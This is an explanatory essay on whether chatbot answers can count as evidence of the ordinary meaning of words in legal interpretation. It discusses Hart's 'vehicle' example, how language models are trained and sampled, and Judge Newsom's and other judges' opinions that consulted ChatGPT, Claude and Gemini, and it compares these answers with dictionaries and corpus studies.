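# Can language model outputs serve as evidence of what words ordinarily mean?

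## What courts mean by ordinary meaning, and how a chatbot answers a question about it

The ordinary meaning of a word or phrase is what ordinary speakers would understand by it in context, as opposed to a technical or specially defined sense. Courts in the United States and many other countries look for it when two sides read a statute, contract or will differently. Judges have mostly relied on dictionaries and their own feel for the language. Since 2024, some have also consulted large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict the next piece of text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Judge Kevin Newsom of a federal appeals court asked them whether "landscaping" covers installing a trampoline and what "physically restrained" means. Whether such answers are evidence depends on what a court is trying to find out and on how a chatbot comes to give one answer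 rather than another.

Law teachers often use an example that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced in 1958. A sign at a gate reads "No vehicles in the park". A man rides through on a bicycle and an officer fines him. Both agree on what happened, so the case depends entirely on whether a bicycle is a "vehicle". Hart thought the rule plainly forbade a car but left open whether it forbade a bicycle, and that question is still unsettled. Lee and Mouritsen's *Judging Ordinary Meaning* recounts that Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner took the rule to cover any "sizable wheeled conveyance" but perhaps not bicycles, while the law professor William Eskridge answered that people commonly consider bicycles vehicles.

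Real cases raise similar questions. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a federal law against moving stolen "vehicles" across state lines did not apply to an airplane. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a criminal law should give fair warning "in language that the common world will understand". The linguist Stefan Gries quotes this passage as an early statement of why ordinary meaning matters.

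Fair warning is one of several reasons courts give words their ordinary meaning. According to Mouritsen's *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, judges also see the rule as a check on themselves, because it separates what the text means from how they feel about the dispute. It also leaves the blame for a bad law with the legislators who wrote it, whom voters can replace. Mouritsen searched a database of American opinions in May 2021 and found the phrase "ordinary meaning" in about 223,000 cases.

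### Textualism and the poll of 100 speakers

Textualism is the view that judges should apply a legal text as an ordinary or reasonable reader would understand its words. It was a minority view when Scalia began arguing for it. The Supreme Court now applies some version of it in virtually every case about a statute, according to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). Even judges who care most about a law's purpose, or about what the parties to a contract intended, usually begin with the ordinary meaning of the words.

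If the test is how readers understand a text, then the answer seems to depend partly on a fact about readers, which a judge can get wrong. Many textualists accept this. Before joining the Supreme Court, Amy Coney Barrett wrote that whether the courts' traditional rules of thumb for reading statutes match ordinary usage is an empirical question, and that if they do not, textualists lose their reason for using them. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia 2020) describes such theories as concerned with how ordinary people would in fact read the text, rather than how an ideal person should read it.

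In *Facebook v. Duguid*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021, Noah Duguid sued under a federal law against robocalls because Facebook kept sending him automated login warnings even though he did not use it, the news site Law & Crime reported. At oral argument, Chief Justice John Roberts asked a lawyer whether the Court's aim was to find the most natural meaning of the statute to an ordinary speaker of English. If so, he asked, wouldn't the most useful method be to "take a poll of 100" such speakers and ask them what it means?

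Roberts's question from the bench bound nobody, and some scholars would resist it. Richard Fallon argued in 2015 that judges cannot settle meaning by taking an opinion poll or by imagining the result of one. Textualists often describe their reader as "reasonable" or "fully competent in the language", and such a reader may be more careful than the people who would answer Roberts's poll. A count of real speakers becomes less informative as a court idealises its reader more. But a chatbot has a clear appeal for a judge who accepts the premise of Roberts's question, because polls take time and money, and a model that has processed an enormous amount of human writing might give the same result in seconds.

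### Four things "ordinary" can mean

Such an answer is hard to check because courts have no agreed definition of ordinary meaning. Lee and Mouritsen observe that judges use the term variously for a possible sense of a word, a common sense, the most frequent sense, or the only sense, and that at other times they seem to have a typical example in mind. Four of the possible readings matter most for the man on the bicycle.

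**The most frequent sense.** Lee and Mouritsen read a random sample of 100 uses of "vehicle" from American newspapers and magazines on the web. Ninety-one of them referred to automobiles and none to a bicycle. If ordinary means most frequent, the rule bars cars but not bicycles. But frequency depends heavily on what people are writing about. In texts from the 1950s, Lee and Mouritsen found that about 30 percent of the uses concerned the space program or missile defence, yet a reader in 1955 is very unlikely to have thought first of a rocket on seeing the sign.

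Ordinary meaning can also be understood as the typical example of a category, which psychologists call the prototype. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Holmes leaned this way in *McBoyle* when he wrote of the picture that the word "vehicle" calls up in the common mind. The typical vehicle has four wheels and an engine, so the cyclist again goes free, and perhaps the rider of a motor scooter does too. Gries (2026), among others, argues that courts should base their account of ordinary meaning on prototypes.

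On one reading, a word's ordinary meaning includes everything the word can properly cover. One dictionary defines a vehicle as "a means of carrying or transporting something". A bicycle fits that definition, so the officer wins. But the definition is too broad, because roller skates and zip lines also carry people. The same dictionary also lists the sense "agent of transmission", which would make a dog with an infection a vehicle and ban it from the park.

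**What most readers would say in this context.** This question is about the whole rule as posted on the gate, and the rest of the sentence can change the answer. Tobia contrasts a rule prohibiting "any and all vehicles", which might well ban bicycles, with one prohibiting only "cars, trucks, and other vehicles", which suggests something closer to a truck. Lee and Mouritsen found a news sentence that mentions riding "bicycles and other vehicles", but also one that counts collisions between bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles, as though bicycles were not vehicles. Circumstances matter too. Fallon doubted that a reasonable reader would apply the rule to an ambulance answering an emergency, although an ambulance is a vehicle by any definition.

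The last of these four is the closest to the definition at the head of this section and the hardest to measure. An experiment by Tobia shows why the form of the question matters. He had 82 people rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that an airplane is a "prototypical" vehicle and that it is "technically" a vehicle, and likewise for nine other items. The two sets of ratings differed. He then compared them with the answers of a separate group who had said yes or no to questions such as "Is an airplane a vehicle?" The share of yes answers matched the "technically" ratings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match) and the "prototypical" ratings less closely (0.72). With only ten items, the exact figures deserve little weight, but people seem to use the broad sense of a word when asked only "Is this a that?"

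Most of the people Tobia asked said that a bicycle is a vehicle, but he asked them about the word and never mentioned a park. Someone could sincerely give that answer and still cycle past a sign banning vehicles from a park, thinking the sign was about cars.

Court decisions have depended on this choice. In *Taniguchi v. Kan Pacific Saipan* (2012), the winning side in a lawsuit wanted to recover what it had paid to have documents translated, under a statute that covers the cost of "interpreters". Six justices held that an interpreter is normally someone who translates speech. Three dissented because people also use the word, acceptably if less often, for someone who translates writing. The justices largely agreed about how people use the word but disagreed about whether a less common but accepted sense counts as ordinary. *Muscarello v. United States* (1998) concerned whether a man "carries"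 a firearm that is locked in the glove compartment of his car. Lee and Mouritsen show that the majority relied at one point on that sense of the word being common and at another on its being the primary one.

Ordinary meaning also depends on whose understanding counts, and as of when. According to Mouritsen, Scalia at different times described it as what an ordinary speaker of English would think the text means, as how an ordinary member of Congress would read it, and as the intent a reasonable person would gather from it when reading it alongside the rest of the law. The date matters because words change meaning, as with "car", which once meant a horse-drawn carriage, and courts generally want the meaning a text had when it was written.

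### How a chatbot produces its answer

In *Legal interpretation and AI*, Janeček and Sartor (2026) put Hart's example to ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking. They asked how to interpret "vehicle" in the rule, and whether the ban includes bicycles and children's bikes. On bicycles, the answer was "Often yes, but not always". According to the longer explanation, the word often means a car, truck or motorbike in everyday speech but can mean anything that transports people or goods in ordinances, and much depends on whether the rule is meant to protect walkers, the grass or the quiet. The response gave a ban on bicycles as the safest assumption.

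This answer is sensible advice for a cyclist, but it is much harder to use as evidence of ordinary meaning. It moves from everyday usage to legal definitions to the likely purpose of the rule, and never estimates how many readers would take the sign to include a bicycle, though nobody had asked it to. Working out what such an answer could be evidence of requires understanding how the chatbot produces it, which Waldon and colleagues explain for lawyers in some detail.

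A chatbot is built on a language model, which assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. After "For a long time I went to bed", a good model gives a high probability to "early" and a very low one to "crackers". The model computes these probabilities from the preceding text using billions of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In **pretraining**, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a vast collection of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust the weights slightly each time to make the right word more probable. Over trillions of examples, the model learns grammar and comes to represent a word differently when the context gives it a different meaning.

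A model at this stage continues text and does not yet answer questions. Waldon and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model that had only been pretrained to write a haiku about a university football team. It wrote that winning contributions would receive a free pass to the next game, as if the request had come from a poster for a competition. Given the question about bicycles, a model like this might well write another question, as if continuing a quiz.

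In **instruction tuning**, developers train the model further on many thousands of example requests, each paired with a suitable reply, and its continuations begin to take the form of answers. **Preference tuning** comes next. In a common version, the model produces two replies to the same request, a human rater (or sometimes another AI system) picks the better one, and the developers adjust the weights to make replies of that kind more probable. Raters may judge a reply on whether it is clear, polite, safe or suitably balanced, as well as whether it is correct. They would probably like a cautious "often yes, but not always", even if it didn't match what the people at the park gate think.

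When someone types a question into a chatbot, the company running the service puts a **system prompt** before it. This contains standing instructions, such as to be helpful and unbiased, that the user normally cannot see. The model also receives the earlier turns of the conversation. Some chatbots search the web and add what they find, so an answer about "vehicle" may in part repeat a dictionary or traffic code. Many recent models, including ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, generate working before the answer, which becomes part of the text they continue. The same model can therefore answer differently in two products, or in one product before and after the company edits its instructions.

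From this text the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the extended text back into the model to get the next. It usually picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called **temperature** controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Before picking, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

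In an invented example, a model answering a yes-or-no question about bicycles gives "yes" a token probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a judge who asked ten times in fresh conversations would get about seven yeses and three noes. At 0.5, the software squares both numbers and rescales them, which makes "yes" about 84 percent likely. At 2, it takes their square roots and rescales them, and "yes" falls to about 60 percent. As the temperature nears zero, the model answers "yes" practically every time. Programmers who access a model directly can often set the temperature themselves, but users of an ordinary chat window seldom can.

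The 0.7 is the probability the model assigns to a token after a particular prompt, and its developers have tuned the model to give replies that raters like. It is not a poll result, so it doesn't show that 70 of Roberts's 100 speakers would say yes. It might match the share of people who would, but checking that requires asking people.

### Reliability and validity

**Reliability** is whether a method gives the same result when someone repeats it or varies it in a trivial way. **Validity** is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is how ordinary speakers understand words. A tape measure that has lost its first two centimetres is reliable, but every length it gives is two centimetres too long. Someone who measures a table by pacing may be right on average over many attempts, but any single attempt could be well off, so a carpenter who has to cut one board couldn't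 rely on it.

A court needs both too. If a chatbot says that a bicycle is a vehicle on Monday and that it is not on Tuesday, at most one answer can be right about the same speakers, and a judge who asked only once has no way of telling which day it was. Steady answers remove that worry and leave the other untouched. Turning the temperature down to zero in the example above would take the answers from seven yeses in ten to ten in ten, and they would be no closer to what cyclists and park keepers understand by the sign. (Legal writers do not all use the words this way. By a "reliable" method Tobia means one that systematically tracks ordinary meaning, which is nearer to validity.)

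Reliability is easier to test than validity, because it only requires asking the model again. Testing validity requires something to compare the answers with, and the sources disagree about whether it exists. Janeček and Sartor hold that there is no precisely defined ground truth against which to check a model's answer about the park. Tobia concedes that nobody has direct access to the facts about eighteenth-century meaning, but points out that today's speakers can be asked. If ordinary meaning is what people now understand by a text, their answers are the natural standard, and Tobia's approach seems better for present-day language. The standard must still match the sense of "ordinary" that the court has in mind. A model that answers yes about the bicycle could be a valid guide to everything "vehicle" can properly cover, but a poor guide to what most people would think the sign at the gate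 forbids.

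## The opinions in which judges consulted chatbots

Judge Kevin Newsom sits on the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In 2024 he wrote two opinions that described asking chatbots questions of ordinary meaning. A judge in Washington, D.C., used ChatGPT in a third case the following year. The judges reported their questions and the chatbots' answers, but those answers did not decide any of the three cases. Newsom also made an argument for the practice that lawyers are still debating.

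### Snell and the in-ground trampoline

James Snell ran a landscaping business in Fairhope, Alabama, and a family hired him to convert their above-ground trampoline to a ground-level one, as Judge Branch (2024) recounts for the court in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. Snell dug a pit, put in a drain and a pump, built retaining walls of concrete block with a wooden cap, then assembled the trampoline and lowered it in. He also planted shrubs and trees, laid sod and set up sprinklers as part of the project. A few years later a girl fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wooden board around it, and her father sued. Snell's insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered injuries arising from the operations it listed, and the only entry was "Insured performs landscaping".

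Snell sued the insurer, and the two sides argued over whether installing a trampoline is landscaping. The trial judge looked at dictionary definitions and held that it is not. The appeals court also ruled for the insurer, but it relied on Snell's insurance application, where he had ticked "No" in response to the question "do you do any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection?" Under Alabama law the application is part of the policy, so Branch concluded that Snell had disclaimed the work he wanted covered. Snell would have lost even if the court had read "landscaping" in his favour.

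Newsom joined that opinion in full, but he had already spent many hours on the word "landscaping." He described that work in a concurrence, a separate, non-binding opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. Newsom (2024) began with dictionaries. Webster's defined landscaping as altering the plant cover of a landscape. The Oxford dictionary also included changing the contours of the ground and adding ornamental features, provided the aim was to make an area look better. Snell's lawyers had offered a broader definition from Wikipedia, which covered any activity that modifies "the visible features of an area of land."

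Newsom couldn't find a single test in these definitions. Landscaping would exclude walkways and accent lights if it had to involve something natural, and if it had to be for looks, it would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which he had once done and considered landscaping. Photographs of Snell's trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why and didn't trust his reaction.

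Newsom wondered aloud, half as a joke, how ChatGPT would answer, and a law clerk typed in "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT defined the word as altering the visible features of an area of land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths, fences and water features as well as plants. This matched Newsom's own impression of how people use the word. The clerk then asked, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered yes, saying that it "can be considered a part of landscaping" because it would change the look and function of the space.

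Newsom put the same two questions to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard produced a similar definition, but gave a conditional answer about the trampoline: it would count under a broad definition of landscaping but not under a narrow one limited to vegetation. The answer ended by describing the question as a matter of opinion. Newsom took the two chatbots' answers to indicate that Snell's work "just might be landscaping".

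Both chatbots defined landscaping in terms of "the visible features of an area of land", the exact phrase in the Wikipedia definition that Snell's lawyers had already quoted in their brief. Newsom does not mention the overlap. The phrase may be common on the web, but the models may also have been reproducing a reference work more than summarising how people talk. ChatGPT then applied that definition to the trampoline. Its phrase "can be considered" concerns everything the word can properly cover, so the answer does not show how many readers of the policy would have called the job landscaping.

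### Newsom's argument for asking a model

Newsom argues mainly from the training data. In his view, ordinary meaning depends on how people talk, and models learn from text that ranges from novels and doctoral dissertations to gossip pages and comment threads. He cites a figure of 400 to 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. That text would include "landscaping" as used on contractors' websites and in do-it-yourself guides, advertisements and idle chat. He infers that a model can usefully predict how ordinary people use the word.

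Newsom calls the relevance of the training data "scarcely debatable", but relevant data do not guarantee that a model's answers about them are accurate. The answers also depend on preference tuning, which rewards replies that raters like. Newsom lists the models' ability to predict ordinary usage accurately among the things "we do know", but he discusses no evidence comparing models' answers with those of speakers. His argument depends more on this ability, which researchers have tested, than on the size of the training data.

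He also argues that models are sensitive to context and can distinguish the bat in an attic from the bat in a baseball player's hands. This is true and useful, but separating two unrelated senses of "bat" is much easier than deciding what one sense of "landscaping" covers. Newsom's own questions also gave the models almost no context. They did not mention insurance, the list of covered operations or the retaining walls.

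Newsom's queries cost nothing, while the full Oxford English Dictionary is behind a paywall and the legal databases that lawyers subscribe to cost far more than a chatbot. He thinks chatbots could make interpretation more democratic, since ordinary people supplied much of the text that models learn from and can query the models themselves.

Newsom's claim that the method is "relatively transparent" is more surprising, because companies keep much of their training data secret and he concedes that nobody can tell which data shaped a given answer. He is comparing chatbots with dictionaries as judges use them. Most readers don't know who wrote a definition or why the senses are in that order, and Scalia and Garner had warned that some dictionaries are produced hastily and cheaply. Judges seldom explain why they chose one definition over others, and a cynic would say they choose the one that suits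 them. Newsom does not accuse his colleagues of this, but he recommends that judges disclose every question they ask a chatbot and every answer it gives, and he printed his own in an appendix.

Disclosure lets a reader see what the judge asked, but not why the chatbot gave the answer it did. The reader may also be unable to repeat the query. For example, Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini when the court published *Snell*.

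Finally, Newsom prefers models to two other methods that try to measure usage. He finds surveys interesting but "wildly impractical", because judges and lawyers have neither the time nor the money to poll people regularly. Critics of corpus linguistics, which studies usage by searching and counting examples in a documented collection of texts, say that whoever compiles the collection has too much discretion over what goes in. Newsom doubts that models necessarily carry the same risk. Yet he explains in a footnote that much of their training text comes from Common Crawl, a set of samples from the web that AI companies refine further for their own purposes. These companies also exercise discretion, and outsiders can see less of it than they can in a published corpus.

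### The limits he states

In *Snell*, Newsom describes himself as a "pretty firm 'maybe'" and spends several pages on objections. He takes seriously that models hallucinate, or produce false statements that look like facts, though he expects this to matter less for the general meaning of a word than for a question with one specific answer. He is also concerned that models may miss the usage of people with little writing online, who may be disproportionately poor, rural or minority speakers.

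A footnote gives an example of a chatbot omitting a regional meaning. In parts of the American South and Midland, a "toboggan" is a knitted cap. When Newsom's chambers asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word, the reply mentioned only the sled. Merriam-Webster listed both. In an insurance policy sold in Alabama, the word could well mean the cap, and a judge from elsewhere who relied on the chatbot would not learn of that sense. Newsom proposes that the judge adjust the question to the context, but the judge would have to suspect already that the word has a regional sense.

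Lawyers and judges could also try several models or wordings until they get the answer they want. Newsom replies that people can do the same with dictionaries, and that full disclosure makes it harder. He thinks the volume of training data makes it close to impossible for litigants to influence a future model by planting text on the web. He accepts that AI companies may be parties to lawsuits and suggests consulting more than one company's model.

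He also reconsidered his own questions and decided that only the general one about the meaning of "landscaping" was proper, because a model, like a dictionary, is best used to find out how people understand a word, not to apply the word to the facts of a case. This restricts the use of models in a meaningful way, but it also limits how much they can help. The general answer did help with the two points the dictionaries had not resolved for him, since it included unnatural features and practical purposes. It did not settle whether a trampoline counts as landscaping, and someone would still have to decide that by intuition.

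He recommends trying different wordings and models and reporting the range of results, asking how confident a model is, and finding a way to limit queries to the period when a text was written. Above all, he rejects judges mechanically applying a chatbot's definition. He would treat the models' outputs as "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries, grammar and the traditional rules for reading legal texts.

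### Deleon and thirty answers about "physically restrained"

Newsom returned to the subject in September 2024, in *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon*. Judge Rosenbaum's (2024) opinion describes a robbery that lasted about a minute. Joseph Deleon asked for cigarettes in a convenience store, pointed a handgun at the cashier across the counter, took the money in the register and $40 worth of stamps, and left. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. The federal Sentencing Guidelines, which courts use to calculate prison terms, raise a robbery's seriousness by two levels if the robber "physically restrained" someone to carry it out or to escape. The trial judge applied the increase, from level 20 to level 22.

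The appeals court upheld the sentence because it was bound by its earlier decisions, under which a robber physically restrains a victim by leaving no alternative but to comply. Rosenbaum wrote the court's opinion and then a concurrence arguing that those decisions were wrong. She looked up "restrain" and "physically" separately, combined the definitions, and concluded that the restraint has to act on the body, whereas a pointed gun acts on the mind. By her count, at least five other federal appeals courts read the phrase roughly as she did, and four read it broadly.

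Newsom agreed with her and added that the whole phrase did not appear in any reputable dictionary he knew of. Combining the meanings of separate words often works, but it would fail badly for "white noise". He thought models might help with such phrases because they learn from whole passages of text. He asked the free version of ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" The reply referred to limiting someone's movement by physical force or a device. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave much the same answer. When he asked Claude again, the answer was shorter and had fewer examples.

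This unsettled him, since a printed dictionary doesn't change between readings. So he ran what he called a "humble little mini-experiment", asking ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new chat each time so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. The thirty replies varied in wording and length, but every one from ChatGPT and Claude referred to physical force, physical means or physical barriers, and Gemini's conveyed the same idea through examples such as holding and tying. He found a "common core" in the idea that restraint requires tangible force applied by bodily contact or by an object. A clerk also put the question to an OpenAI model through a developer's tool, with the temperature at zero, and got a similar definition.

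Newsom alone classified the answers, and he already held the view they seemed to support. Some of the answers fit his summary loosely. One of Claude's ten lists "blocking their path" as a way of physically restraining someone, which needs no contact and no device. Two of the decisions Rosenbaum counted on the broad side involved robbers with guns who blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank. None of the thirty queries mentioned a gun, so the replies show how the models define the phrase in general, but not whether they would have described the cashier as physically restrained.

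Newsom gives two reasons for no longer worrying about the variation. The first is that chatbot makers build in some randomness on purpose. The second is that people's answers would vary too. The ideal measure of ordinary meaning, he writes, would be a survey of every living speaker of American English. If someone asked millions of people what "physically restrained" means, no two would use exactly the same words, but their answers would share a core, and that core is the ordinary meaning. His *Deleon* concurrence therefore treats a little variation in a model's answers as a virtue, because it resembles the variation among speakers.

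The resemblance is real, but it supports his argument less than he wants. Ten people in the street have learned English from different families, jobs and towns, whereas ten fresh chats with one model all sample from the same weights. The spread between the chats depends partly on the temperature setting, so it doesn't measure how far people differ. A stable core in the answers is evidence that the model is consistent, but not that it is right about ordinary meaning. Adding two more models helps somewhat, though all three probably learned from much of the same web text. Other researchers have repeated and reworded his questions far more extensively.

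Newsom writes that he is unsure whether anyone has found the right method for extracting the common core from a model, or whether existing models can realistically provide it. He again proposes only an "auxiliary role" for them.

### Ross and the dog in the hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), Judges Shanker, Howard and Deahl reviewed a conviction for animal cruelty in the District of Columbia. Niya Ross had left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day, with the windows open a few inches. Prosecutors had no evidence of the temperature inside the car, and the animal control officer testified that the dog looked fine. The prosecutors argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in such conditions. Shanker, writing for himself and Howard, held that common knowledge could not substitute for the missing evidence in a criminal case, and reversed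 the conviction.

Deahl dissented. To examine what he had called common knowledge, he asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car under those conditions. The answer was an unequivocal yes. He then asked about the facts of *Jordan*, a 1970 case in which the same court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outdoors for five hours at about 25 degrees. This time the answer was that it depends on the dog's coat, health and shelter, among other things. Deahl thought the contrast matched both his common sense and the right result in each case. He had his three law clerks put the question about the car to ChatGPT as well, and all three answers began with "Yes".

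The majority replied with a ChatGPT query of its own. In an earlier case, *Long*, the court had held that a jury could not infer, without more evidence, that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid in decent condition was worth at least $1,000. Shanker and colleagues report that ChatGPT, asked about such a car, estimated its likely value at $3,000 to $5,000. If a confident answer from ChatGPT were enough, the court would have decided *Long* the other way. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt". ChatGPT answered that it probably was, but that this depended on mileage, condition and other factors, so each side had found a wording whose answer helped its own argument.

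None of these questions concerned the meaning of a word. The statute required "protection from the weather", but nobody asked ChatGPT what that phrase means to ordinary people. Deahl asked whether something was harmful to support a claim about what people know, and he distinguished between the two. He wrote in a footnote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, because it can answer questions that most people can't. For example, it had correctly told him that the forty-first element is niobium. He argued only that a belief is somewhat more likely to be common knowledge if it is true, and much less likely if it is false.

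His footnote is still relevant to ordinary meaning, because a model trained on dictionaries, statutes and technical manuals may give a correct definition that few readers of a policy or a park sign would have in mind.

Howard, who had joined the majority, wrote separately because this was his court's first published discussion of using AI in its decisions. He approved of what both colleagues had done, since neither had let the tool make the decision. He worried about bias and confidentiality. Loading the briefs into a commercial chatbot before argument might reveal which judges are on the case, and drafting with one might leak the court's deliberations. He saw no such danger in the general questions asked in *Ross*.

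### Reactions since the three opinions

Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, examined both of Newsom's concurrences and concluded that practical problems make wide adoption undesirable for now, but expects the practice to spread. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) is harsher, arguing that models are not yet fit for judges' chambers because their answers are too inconsistent and because nobody has shown that they measure the right thing. It mainly criticizes a 2024 article by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, which Newsom had relied on in *Snell*. Scher (2026) raises a problem of judicial ethics that would remain even if the answers were good. Judges may not normally discuss a pending case with outsiders without the parties' knowledge, and Scher argues that relying on a chatbot may amount to doing so.

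Newsom has kept developing his view outside court. Ronald Sandgrund, an insurance lawyer, summarises the latest version in *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). In a 2026 article, Newsom and his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick, distinguish a text's ordinary meaning, which they regard as abstract, from its ordinary understanding, which includes the unspoken assumptions readers bring to it. In one of their examples, a railway requires tickets for animals, and a teacher boards with a basket of live snails. Snails are animals, but hardly anyone would expect them to need tickets. Newsom and Frederick think models may give some insight into this kind of understanding. This use is more ambitious than defining "landscaping", and ordinary understanding is closer to what most courts say they are looking for.

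Sandgrund's article, written for practising lawyers in August 2026, draws on *Snell* and *Deleon*, which Newsom wrote roughly two years earlier using the models of the time. His own informal test gives some idea of how much the models have changed since. For nearly three years, he asked chatbots to explain Wilderness Frisbee, an obscure game with, as far as he knows, a single published description. No two answers matched, and the fabrications got worse over time. Then, in June 2026, three leading models suddenly gave accurate and consistent accounts. But he could check those answers against the game's written rules, and there are no such rules for what "landscaping" means.

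Published opinions also give only a partial picture of how judges use chatbots, because a judge can consult one without mentioning it. The three cases do show what the judges did and why. Newsom compared the models' answers with dictionaries, with each other and with his own sense of the words, and he noted in both of his cases that the definition he got was close to what he already thought. Nobody asked ordinary speakers whether Snell had been landscaping or whether the cashier had been physically restrained.

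## Dictionaries, corpora and surveys as evidence of usage

Newsom defends chatbots partly by criticizing the alternatives. He argues that judges can pick the dictionary that suits them, surveys take too long, and corpora depend on whoever compiles them. Each of these older methods measures something different about a word, and researchers know a good deal about how each one fails. A chatbot adds evidence only if it does better than these methods or at least fails in different ways.

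### Dictionaries

Lexicographers read many examples of a word, sort them into senses, and write a short definition for each sense, which has to cover odd cases as well as typical ones. A judge can learn from a definition that people use the word in a certain way, but seldom how often they do or where the sense stops. The legal linguist Lawrence Solan, quoted in Gries's *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation* (2026), called a definition at best "a decent two-line approximation" of a word's meaning. Judges sometimes treat the first sense in an entry as the main one, although some dictionaries put the oldest sense first. According to research that Gries cites, the Supreme Court hardly used dictionaries before 1987 and now cites them in up to a third of its decisions on statutes.

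*Smith v. United States* (1993) shows how relying on dictionaries can mislead a court. Smith offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine, and a federal statute lengthened the sentence of anyone who used a firearm in a drug crime. The majority ruled against him, citing dictionary definitions of "use" broad enough to include bartering. Scalia dissented, arguing that how people can use a word differs from how they ordinarily use it. Gries and a colleague later examined 159 examples of "use" followed by a word for a weapon, and none referred to trading the weapon.

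Judges know that dictionary definitions tend to be broad. Tobia searched American court opinions for "dictionary" near "broad" or "narrow", and "broad" made up about 70 percent of the matches. In several of the Supreme Court passages, the justices gave a definition's breadth as a reason not to follow it. Judges can therefore choose when to follow a definition, and Tobia found signs that politics affects that choice. Republican appointees more often cite eighteenth-century dictionaries to read the right to "keep and bear Arms" broadly, but they read the definitions narrowly for "cruel and unusual punishments". Democratic appointees cite dictionaries less, and show the reverse pattern when they do.

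### A corpus study of "vehicle"

Corpus linguistics is meant to replace a judge's choice of definition with a count of how often a word is used in each sense. Thomas Lee brought the method into American courts in 2011 as a justice of the Utah Supreme Court. In an adoption case, he read 500 sample sentences containing "custody" and found that writers using the word in the context of family law were most often discussing divorce. His later work with Mouritsen on "vehicle" is the best-known example of the method.

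A researcher choosing a corpus first decides whose language matters, and from what period. *Judging Ordinary Meaning* explains that a court concerned with fair notice to the public needs a broad range of everyday writing, while a court looking for what legislators intended might prefer texts by people who resemble members of Congress. For present-day usage, Lee and Mouritsen chose News on the Web, a collection of online newspapers and magazines. That choice affects the results for a word like "vehicle", because newspapers report car crashes and car sales far more than bicycle rides.

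**Searching.** The search should match the legal text as closely as possible. To study "carries a firearm", a researcher would look for sentences in which a person carries a weapon, since "carry" can mean something different when the object is a disease or a grudge. A poorly designed search can predetermine the result. In *Muscarello*, the case about the gun in the glove compartment, Justice Stephen Breyer searched newspapers for sentences containing "carry", "vehicle" and "weapon" together, and estimated that perhaps more than a third were about carrying guns in cars. Gries objects that Breyer needed to know how often people who write about carrying a gun mean carrying it in a car, which he couldn't learn from a search that only returned sentences containing "vehicle".

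A corpus search for a common word returns far more results than anyone can read, so the researcher takes a random sample. Each result is a concordance line, which shows the word with a little text on either side. In one line for "vehicle", a driver lost control of it on a wet road. Lee and Mouritsen's 100 lines included no bicycles, but bicycles could still account for as many as 3 percent of all uses. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain no bicycles about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048).

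Next, someone codes each line by assigning it to a sense from a list, usually based on dictionary definitions. This takes judgment, since a line saying that police "stopped the vehicle" probably refers to a car but could refer to a motorcycle. Lee and Mouritsen concede that dividing a word into senses is subjective, so a careful study has at least two people code the lines separately and compares their results.

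The percentage of lines on which coders agree can overstate their reliability when one sense dominates. Suppose that two coders each label 90 of 100 lines "automobile" and 10 "other". If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 82 lines (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 94, that is 12 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 18. This ratio, 0.67, is Cohen's kappa. Newsom's sorting of his thirty chatbot answers had no such check.

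**Counting neighbouring words.** Software can also list a word's collocates, the words that appear near it most often. For "vehicle" these include "electric", "motor", "charging" and "traffic". Lee and Mouritsen noted that the list included neither "airplane" nor "bicycle", and took it as further evidence that "vehicle" usually refers to cars. But the list also includes "unmanned", "aerial" and "lunar", presumably from phrases such as "unmanned aerial vehicle", so people do call flying machines vehicles, at least in set phrases.

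The great majority of the corpus lines that Lee and Mouritsen examined referred to automobiles. They concluded that the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" is "automobile" if "ordinary" means most common. They left the question of whether it does to legal theory. They also found no line or collocate that used "vehicle" for an airplane, so they asked whether this was "even a possible sense" of the word.

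### Why a missing example proves little

Tobia uses the term "Nonappearance Fallacy" for the inference that a thing falls outside a word's ordinary meaning because no example of it turns up in a corpus. People usually choose a more specific word when they have one. A swimmer who spots a shark doesn't warn others about a big fish, but practically everyone agrees that a shark is a fish. Similarly, someone writing about an airplane or a bicycle will use the specific word, but may still think that both are vehicles.

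A corpus also depends on what its writers had occasion to mention. Solan and the linguist Tammy Gales give the example of the blue pitta, a bird that American texts hardly ever discuss because it lives in Asia. An American who saw one would call it a bird at once, so its absence from a corpus doesn't show that the ordinary meaning of "bird" excludes it.

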